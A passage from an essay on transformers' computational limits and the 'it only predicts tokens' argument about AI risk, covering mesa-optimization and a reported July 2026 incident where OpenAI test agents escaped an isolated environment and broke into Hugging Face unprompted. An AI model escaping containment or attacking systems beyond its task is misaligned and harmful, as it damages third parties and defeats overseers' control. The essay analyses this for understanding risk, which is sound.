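| Cups 2 and 4 | E A D C B |

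Ball A ends up in cup 2. A model given only the list of swaps has to work this out without the rows in between. Counting how often each pair of cups changed places is not enough, because the order of the swaps matters. After the first two swaps, ball A is in cup 3, but if those two had happened in the opposite order, it would be in cup 2.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that following chess moves, evaluating code and keeping track of things in a story can all contain the same problem as the cups and balls. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) adds that any task in the relevant family can be converted into one about rearranging five or more objects.

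Two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, so we can save time by combining the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all in parallel. Each round halves the list, so a thousand swaps take only ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the list, though, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed. Fixed-depth shortcuts exist for four balls, even though order matters there too, but nobody has found one for five. Such a shortcut would put the five-ball problem in TC⁰, and TC⁰ would then equal NC¹, a class of problems for circuits of ordinary gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls it a widely believed conjecture that the two classes differ.

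The theorem concerns lists that grow without limit, so a real model might still handle any list a user would give it. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how long an input a given number of layers can handle in *finite-state* tasks, where a system reads one symbol at a time and only has to remember which of a fixed number of states it is in. The shell game is one of these tasks, because five balls have only 120 arrangements. With the right parameters, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for up to 440,000, so the length doubles with every four extra layers. An 80-layer model could therefore follow a very long shell game in a single pass if training found suitable parameters.

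### Writing down the arrangement

All this concerns a model that answers without first generating other text. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022 that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that uses its own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

A model that writes out the rows of the table needs much less depth. Each row depends only on the row before it and one swap, so no single pass has to combine more than that. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses this format in a task with five objects, where the chain of thought records the complete arrangement after every swap. The difference also showed up in a test of combining rearrangements in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), where accuracy without a chain of thought was mostly about 20%, the same as picking one of five answers at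 random.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the limit rises with the number of tokens the model writes before its answer.

| Tokens written for an input of $n$ tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most, problems that need very little working memory |
| About $n$ | All finite-state tasks, including the shell game |
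| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

For the last row, they proved that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction of the head's next move, so the growing text serves as the machine's memory. To carry out the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find where the head is now, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote there.

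A transformer still can't solve some problems with a chain of this length, but no ordinary program can solve them in a comparable time either. For an input of 10,000 tokens, however, $n^2$ steps means 100 million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. The proof also makes some idealised assumptions about attention and how the network rescales its vectors, and it establishes only that suitable parameters exist. Malach's theorem covers learning them, but for simpler predictors and only if the training text contains the worked steps.

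### How many steps a problem needs

Transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed more steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even a slight increase in how fast the number of steps can grow with input length $n$, such as from $n$ to $n^{1.01}$, makes new problems solvable. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. Le and colleagues assume that the increase never helps, then derive a contradiction by padding inputs with meaningless symbols. Padding makes an input longer, so the same number of steps is smaller relative to its length. This lets them extend the assumption to faster and faster growth rates, until it contradicts a 1965 theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. So no fixed rate of growth is enough for every solvable problem. The 2026 result doesn't identify an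 everyday problem that needs the extra steps, though.

Other results concern particular problems. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study an idealised transformer in which each attention operation takes information from exactly one token. They prove that the length of its chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for multiplying numbers, finding a median, checking whether a network of links connects two points, and computing *parity*, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s.

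The proof shows that if the chain is too short, one can fix some of the bits so that attention always goes to them and the rest don't affect the answer. But every bit affects parity, so a short chain can't be right for every string. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, the transformers did well when they wrote down the parity so far after every bit. They also managed when they recorded it only at every second or third bit, but not when they recorded it much less often.

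*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different idealisation, which limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part while the model produces one token. It too proves that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for three problems: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s (*majority*), finding a path between two points, and finding two numbers in a list that, together with the last one, add up to a multiple of a given number.

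Parity is easy under this idealisation, because the parity of everything so far is a single bit, which can pass from one part of the text to the other. Under a different idealisation, Amiri and colleagues count parity among the problems that need a long chain of thought. These lower bounds therefore depend on which simplified transformer the researchers choose, and real transformers don't match either one exactly.

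### What trained models do

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on their three problems, with sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems got larger. With any level of reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for two of the problems at the largest size, and its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. So a developer who sets the same reasoning limit for every input should expect failures once the inputs are long enough.

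GPT-5.2 couldn't reliably compute the majority of 101 bits, which is surprising given the earlier theorem. A single threshold gate computes majority, so it is about as easy as a problem in TC⁰ can be, and the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer solving it in one pass. Parity is also in TC⁰, yet transformers have great difficulty learning it for long strings. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's explanation that flipping any bit changes the answer, so a transformer can represent parity only with very finely balanced parameters, which gradient descent seldom finds.

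A model may also fail to use a method available to it. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to use its answer to count the 1s step by step, it often refused or gave a wrong total without writing out the steps. With internal reasoning on, it got nearly all of these questions right, probably by counting.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes the closest recent test to the shell game. Ten models had to follow 1,000 events in documents about swapping rooms. Three solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. The theorems allow any of these models to succeed by writing down each arrangement, but they don't predict which ones will. Models usually interpret a single event correctly but have difficulty combining events. One wrong arrangement makes all the later ones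 wrong unless the model corrects it, so LeCun's formula fits this task better than most. A model that can run code could instead write a short program to do the tracking.

Relating such theorems to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. A worst-case theorem applies to a model that must be right on every input of every length. Users give a model particular inputs of limited length, and can often accept a few mistakes. A model can therefore be useful on a problem that the theorem excludes, or bad at one that it allows.

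These theorems are still the best support a critic can get from how the network calculates. They justify distrusting an immediate answer to a long problem in which each step depends on the one before. But the proofs depend on the number of layers, the numerical precision and the number of written steps. A network that repeated its layers more often for longer inputs would do the same sort of matrix multiplication but would not be subject to the TC⁰ limit.

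### Where to stop reducing

The arithmetic also poses a problem for the claim that a model only predicts tokens, because it raises Grzankowski and colleagues' question about where to stop reducing. Token prediction can be described as operations on numbers, those operations as transistors switching, and the switching as electrons moving. If a lower-level description always ruled out a higher-level one, "it predicts tokens" would be ruled out too, and the remaining description would also fit a calculator.

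Anyone who describes a model as predicting tokens, rather than as doing arithmetic, needs a reason to stop at that level. Grzankowski and colleagues base theirs on the model's training, but because that includes post-training, their reason also leads them beyond prediction. Another possible reason is that prediction explains things that arithmetic alone doesn't. When GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", the multiplications produced the mistake, but the mistake makes sense only if we know that "own" was the more probable word. This is a good reason, and it also justifies using a higher-level description than prediction when that explains more. The network that added modulo 113 was a next-token predictor, but to explain why it gave the right answer to sums it had never seen, we need to know that it added by rotation.

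Grzankowski and colleagues compare the slogan to the gene's-eye view in biology, the view that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, even though this disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand this, a biologist has to follow selection on the whole genome as well as on the gene. Similarly, they argue, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but this doesn't explain the structure of the paragraph or how the model learned to produce it.

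The analogy shows that a higher-level description can be useful, but not which descriptions are true of a given model. The best level of description also depends on the question. Counting multiplications is a sensible way to estimate how much electricity a model will use. To predict whether the model will lose track of a ball after 1,000 swaps, it is more useful to know whether it writes down each arrangement and how often it gets a single swap wrong.

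## From "only a predictor" to "no catastrophic risk"

People also use "it only predicts" and "it only multiplies" in arguments about whether AI is dangerous. Grzankowski and colleagues reject the slogan, but they explain why it is reassuring. If AI systems really were just next-token predictors, they write, it would be "hard to see why we should think they might pose an existential threat".

Writers who reassure their readers this way seldom spell out the steps. A full version of the argument needs three premises:

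1. The system only predicts tokens, or only does arithmetic.
2. Nothing that only does this can reason, plan or have goals.
3. An AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it could reason, plan and have goals.
4. So the system poses no catastrophic risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. But showing that a premise is false doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Companies now train models on more than prediction, which already weakens the first premise, and chess engines show that arithmetic can at least choose good moves. A careful sceptic can grant that models reason and plan, deny that they have goals, and still reach the conclusion if a catastrophe requires goals. The best-known dismissal of AI risk takes roughly this narrower form.

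### Andreessen's toaster and Amodei's reply

Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, has invested billions of dollars in AI companies. In a 2023 essay for the firm, he argued that AI could save the world and called the idea that it will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He described AI as "math – code – computers" that people build, own and control. He wrote that it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

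Andreessen defines AI as the use of mathematics and code to teach computers to "understand, synthesize, and generate knowledge" much as people do, so he doesn't think it is weak. He argues, without mentioning token prediction, that evolution gave animals motives by making them compete to survive, and that AI, which isn't alive and has no such history, has no motive to kill anyone. This explains where animal motives came from, but it doesn't show that only evolution can produce a system that pursues a goal. A chess program isn't alive, yet it reliably chooses moves that lead to checkmate. Andreessen would have to explain why that sort of pursuit could never be dangerous in a more capable machine.

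His conclusion is also narrower than "no catastrophic risk". He rejects four common fears about AI but accepts a fifth, that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do bad things. One of his examples is building a bioweapon, which he says is already a crime. He thinks law enforcement and defensive uses of AI can deal with such crimes. He says the scariest risk may be that China wins the race to dominate AI.

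In March 2024, Andreessen tweeted that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to this kind of argument at a conference that November. *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) quotes him as asking "Isn't your brain just math?" Amodei pointed out that neurons add up signals too, and said that by the same logic "we shouldn't be afraid of Hitler, it's just math".

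Amodei's joke works as a counterexample. If brains are "just math" and being just math made things harmless, nobody would ever have been dangerous. Andreessen could reply that a brain is living tissue and that mathematics only describes what it does. But mathematics also only describes what a data centre does. The data centre itself is a physical thing that uses electricity, and its output can move money or control machinery.

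The tweet, however, was about regulation. Code is easy to copy and hard to restrict whether or not it is dangerous, so Amodei's reply doesn't address that point. His reply also doesn't show that AI is dangerous. At the same event he conceded that the models of the day were "not smart enough" and "not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk.

That concession is better reassurance than "just math", because people can check it and it can stop being true. GPT-2 ran on matrix multiplication in 2019, and so do the 2026 agents that can work for hours without help, so we can't tell from "just math" whether the risk has grown in between.

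### What would make the bridging premise true

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates the redescription fallacy with a piano. It would be silly to conclude that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, or that a brain can't think because its activity consists of neurons firing. In each case, someone has described the same thing at a lower level, as if this showed that the higher-level description is false.

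They accept that such an argument can be valid if it comes with evidence that the type of system described is inherently incapable of the thing in question. For example, a piano's hammers leave the strings as soon as they strike them, so a pianist can't make a single note swell while it sounds, as a violinist can. Here, a fact about the hammers rules out one specific musical effect.

The shell game theorem has the same structure. It shows that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, a particular type of network can't do a particular task. To defend the bridging premise in the same way, a critic would have to define planning or having a goal, and then show that no token predictor can do it. Writers who use the slogan to dismiss AI risk rarely attempt either.

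In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, suggests a way to find out whether a critic has a definite capacity in mind. Gilestro asks the critic to imagine that models keep improving at their recent rate, and to say at what point their behaviour would no longer be mere mimicry. The answer has to be a test that someone could run, and passing it has to count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. The critic also has to commit to the test before the results come in.

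Gilestro, who works on insects, sees the same dispute in that field. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. On their own turn, they rolled the closest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved, so they weren't simply copying. Gilestro complains that sceptics respond to each finding like this by insisting that insects act on reflex.

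Andreessen makes a similar demand of people who fear AI. He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Both demands are fair, and neither side can meet them by pointing to the training objective or the arithmetic.

A critic can instead point to a model's failures. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare this to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor should become less confident that the student understands arithmetic, since the student may have memorised reused questions. This is a legitimate way to argue that a model lacks an ability, but failures can have other causes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah's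 Ark, and we don't conclude from this that they can't check a fact.

*Deflating Deflationism* applies this to models that miscount the r's in "strawberry". The model receives tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not separate letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. This is probably only part of the explanation, because McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a thousand single-token words and it could spell nearly all of them. People who excuse a model's failures need evidence for the excuse. Otherwise no failure could count against an ability, and their view would be as hard to test as a blanket denial.

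Millière and Buckner recommend starting from the sceptical hypothesis that a model only retrieves stored answers, like Block's conversation machine, and then looking for evidence against it. Animal psychologists have long used a similar rule, trying simple explanations such as reflexes before more elaborate ones. A sceptic who takes this approach doesn't need the bridging premise, but has to give up the simple explanation when experiments count against it.

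### Comparisons with evolution and the brain

Hussain and colleagues use the name "justaism" for dismissals built on the word "just". Their joke that humans are "just next-child producers" shows that a simple objective can produce a complex system, since natural selection eventually produced people who prove theorems.

But selection for reproduction also produced oak trees. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and just follow heuristics that evolution selected. Someone who knew only that a process rewarded reproduction couldn't tell whether it would produce an oak or a mathematician. Likewise, we can't tell whether a model thinks just from knowing that its training rewarded prediction.

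Astral Codex Ten makes a closer comparison, in which the companies that design AI correspond to evolution and next-token training corresponds to predictive coding. A genome can't contain everything an animal needs to know, such as its mother's face, so evolution equipped animals to learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child might learn to add partly because addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

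Astral Codex Ten admits that the popular version, which compares next-token training directly with evolution, is "slightly off" because it mixes up two levels. It also describes predictive coding as a very close but inexact match for next-token prediction. Hussain and colleagues use the brain comparison mainly as a challenge. If learning to predict can't produce thought, and predictive theories of the brain are right, then people don't think either. A critic can answer this by rejecting those theories or by finding a relevant difference between brains and models.

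One of several candidates for such a difference is that an animal acts on its predictions, and its actions change what it senses next. If it misjudges where a tiger will jump, it may be killed. During pretraining, the text is fixed, so the model's outputs can't change the next passage. Reinforcement learning with tools is more like the animal's situation, because the results of the model's actions affect its reward.

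Hussain and colleagues themselves suggest other differences. Our ancestors had complex nervous systems and competed for resources, which may have favoured intermediate aims that encourage thinking. But the researchers also argue that text could make up for some of this, because people write for reasons, and a model that captured those reasons would predict their words better.

Because people have already done the thinking, a model trained on their writing could also have less need to learn to reason. It can often copy a conclusion without working it out, whereas evolution had no answers to copy. The orbit model predicted planets' positions without having learned gravity, so good prediction does not always bring the expected understanding.

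Astral Codex Ten goes beyond what the comparison supports when it says that the processes prediction has created look like "good, normal thinking" in both humans and AIs. The article's evidence from inside a model concerns line breaks. Hussain and colleagues are more cautious. They don't argue that models think, and they exempt from their criticism researchers who document particular weaknesses and those who, like Bender and Koller, argue from the difference between form and meaning.

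### What training rewards and what a model pursues

The bridging premise also includes the claim that models have no goals. The training objective is easy to confuse with a goal of the trained system, but Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything.

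Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters with a low loss. The network it produces may or may not be one. If it is, they call its internal objective a *mesa-objective*, from a Greek word for "below". This objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, and the programmers don't choose it.

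Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The training program rewards it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. Suppose we put each agent in a maze with a blue door and a red box. The last row of the table adds an agent with no goal.

| What the agent has learned | Reward in training | In the new maze |
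|---|---|---|
| To reach doors | Full | Goes to the blue door |
| To reach red things | Full | Goes to the red box |
| Habits that suited the training mazes | Up to full | Depends on the habits |

The agent that heads for red things is the worrying one, because it may still navigate mazes very well. Its abilities carry over to the new maze, but the aim its designers intended doesn't.

Likewise, a language model's training objective doesn't determine what the network has learned. Training a model only to predict text therefore doesn't prove that it wants nothing, or that it wants to predict. A chatbot that wanted to predict its user's next message might steer the conversation towards dull exchanges, which are easier to predict. Pretraining doesn't reward such steering, because the model can't alter the text it is predicting.

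People are again the usual example. Evolution selected them for passing on their genes, but few people care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect this analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They use it to explain the idea and, to some extent, to show that such a mismatch can occur. We can't infer from it how often gradient descent produces one.

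Whether today's models have goals remains an open question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply existing philosophical theories of belief and desire to it. They find strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world. To assess whether a model has goals, they ask whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of an aim. The way models play games suggests that the outputs might be, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider the evidence decisive.

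The answer may also depend on the software around the model. Gilestro thinks that a base model has no goals, while a chat model behaves as if it had goals because of its post-training and its prompt. A model with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals by itself. So even if a base model has no goals, an agent built on top of it could have them.

Behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because their definition concerns what happens inside it. They say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. To judge risk, it may be enough to know whether the system keeps adjusting its actions until it reaches some result, and what it does when people get in the way.

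### Which harms depend only on behaviour

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the virus didn't reason, plan or want anything. So catastrophes in general don't require those capacities. But an AI system can't spread from body to body, so it would have to do harm in some other way, and the capacities it would need depend on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Where the aim comes from | What the system has to do |
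|---|---|---|
| People rely on a false answer | Nobody aims at harm | Produce a plausible mistake |
| Someone uses the system in an attack | The attacker | Do skilled work on request |
| The system completes a task by harmful means | Whoever set the task | Carry out a series of steps that nobody authorised |
| The system resists control for ends of its own | The system | Keep to those ends across tasks and get round the people trying to stop it |

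The last case is the only one in which the system needs goals that no person gave it. A blog post, *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*, makes this objection to Andreessen. The post agrees with almost everything else in his essay, but observes that a system without a will of its own could still act against people's interests. It adds that whether AI will come alive has no direct bearing on whether it could kill us.

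To resist control, a system would need only to behave in certain ways. If models lack real understanding or genuine desire, as a critic might say, that lack can protect people only if it changes what a model does in some situation. Researchers can look for such a difference in tests.

A critic might answer that the difference will appear only in unfamiliar situations, and that taking power from humans would involve many of them. This is a serious reply, because the orbit model did well until Vafa and colleagues gave it a new kind of question, and an AI system might likewise fail at a long task unlike anything in its training. But the critic is now predicting how models will perform, and would have to revise that prediction if models began to succeed at long, unfamiliar tasks.

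### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around 1,200 agents were involved, according to Social Europe, and nobody had told them to attack the platform. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then wrote a very popular account in which "AI civilizations" rose, perished and rose again, and commentators began arguing about how to describe the agents.

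Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints a reply by Anil Seth, who writes about AI and consciousness. Seth accepts that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" but denies that they wanted, thought or felt anything. He compares them to water finding its way down a slope.

Seth's comparison to water running downhill isn't very reassuring, since that water can flood a town, and he doesn't mean it to be. He thinks the incident shows that companies need to massively improve their testing and containment. He fears that talk of desperate or dying agents will distract people from those failures, mislead them about the causes, and encourage calls for AI rights. His claim that agents "do what their code tells them to do" is less helpful. The attack on Hugging Face came from parameters that training had set, not from an instruction a programmer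 wrote, and people can't read those parameters as they read ordinary code.

In an interview with Mounk, Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, objects to the popular story. He says that the thousand agents were one program running many times in parallel, and that the test environment had failed, so they didn't "break out". He blames incompetence and negligence at the company. But he still calls Hugging Face the victim, and he compares the test to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens.

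A writer for Social Europe argues that the incident shows how little agency these systems have. The writer defines agency as the ability to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by seeing whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. At least 30% of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, yet the agents kept working on them. The writer attributes the attack to a mistaken assumption about how OpenAI would score the test, and thinks an agent with its own goals would have questioned the impossible tasks or tried to escape for the sake of freedom.

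A minority of the agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical. The writer attributes this to statistical variation, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. This is reasonable, but it leaves unclear which refusals would count as evidence of agency. Consistent refusal is one possible answer, but developers can train a model to do that. It also isn't obvious that a system with its own goals would value freedom.

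The same writer still describes such a system as "an extremely dangerous instrument" and calls for urgent governance. These commentators agree that the agents took harmful actions and that somebody should have prevented them. They disagree about whether words like "want" and "decide" apply to the agents, but Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion either way.

Either description is a problem for the dismissal. If the agents had goals, a system built on a token predictor can have goals, and the bridging premise is false. If they had none, a system without goals carried out a large, coordinated attack. A defender can correctly say that the attack was not a catastrophe, and can argue that much greater harm would require real goals. But they would then need to explain why a system without goals couldn't cause that harm by carrying out a harmful task with enough skill.

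The choice of description does matter for predicting what such agents will do next. If the attack came from the assigned tasks, better tasks, better training and better containment should make a repeat less likely. If the agents had lasting goals of their own, they might work against each new control. One test would be to give agents unrelated tasks and see whether they keep pursuing the same result even though no one assigned it.

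According to the Social Europe account, OpenAI had cleared its systems between an earlier round of training and the test, but the agents went back to coordinating and hacking because training had reinforced that behaviour. This doesn't fit neatly into either description, because nobody had assigned the behaviour as a goal, yet it lasted beyond the tasks that first produced it. Such a learned habit could be dangerous even if it falls well short of what philosophers mean by a desire.

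### Sceptics who don't need the slogan

Kaplan's view of the risk doesn't depend on models being simple. According to Mounk, he has argued at times that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. He also thinks AI systems can do a lot of damage. He compares them to a children's toy whose maker didn't realise a child could choke on it, and he wants companies to test them properly. But he considers human extinction from AI about as likely as an alien invasion. He can't rule extinction out, but he ranks nuclear and biological war far above it as risks.

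Part of his case is that the fear comes from science fiction. Andreessen similarly describes the worry about AI as a moral panic and a cult. But people can fear a real danger for bad reasons, so these explanations don't show that the fear is mistaken. The comparison with aliens also seems too dismissive, because investigators have real incidents involving AI agents to study.

Someone with Kaplan's view could make the stronger argument that a break-in is very far from human extinction. To cause extinction, a system would have to gain resources, keep them, and act in the physical world while people tried to stop it. It could fail at any of these steps, and an account of extinction that leaves them out is as incomplete as the slogan. This argument is compatible with models being highly capable, and researchers could measure some of the things it depends on, such as how long agents can act without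 detection and how quickly people can shut them down.

Andreessen's claim that people control AI could support a similar argument. If people reliably controlled AI, that would be a good reason to expect little danger, whatever the systems were made of. But OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026, so people don't automatically control the machines they build and own. According to Kaplan, it failed because the company had deliberately switched off the models' safety controls and then run a bad test. If he is right, competent engineers could prevent many such failures, and the risk would depend partly on how often companies are careless.

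Deliberate misuse is harder for these sceptics to dismiss. Kaplan counts biological warfare among the real threats to humanity, and Andreessen accepts that AI will help terrorists and hostile governments. Someone who holds both views has reason to think that AI could make a catastrophe more likely, even if no AI system ever has a goal of its own. Andreessen answers that defenders will have AI too. Whether this is enough depends on how much AI helps each side and how quickly defenders can act. We can't work out either from the training objective or the arithmetic.
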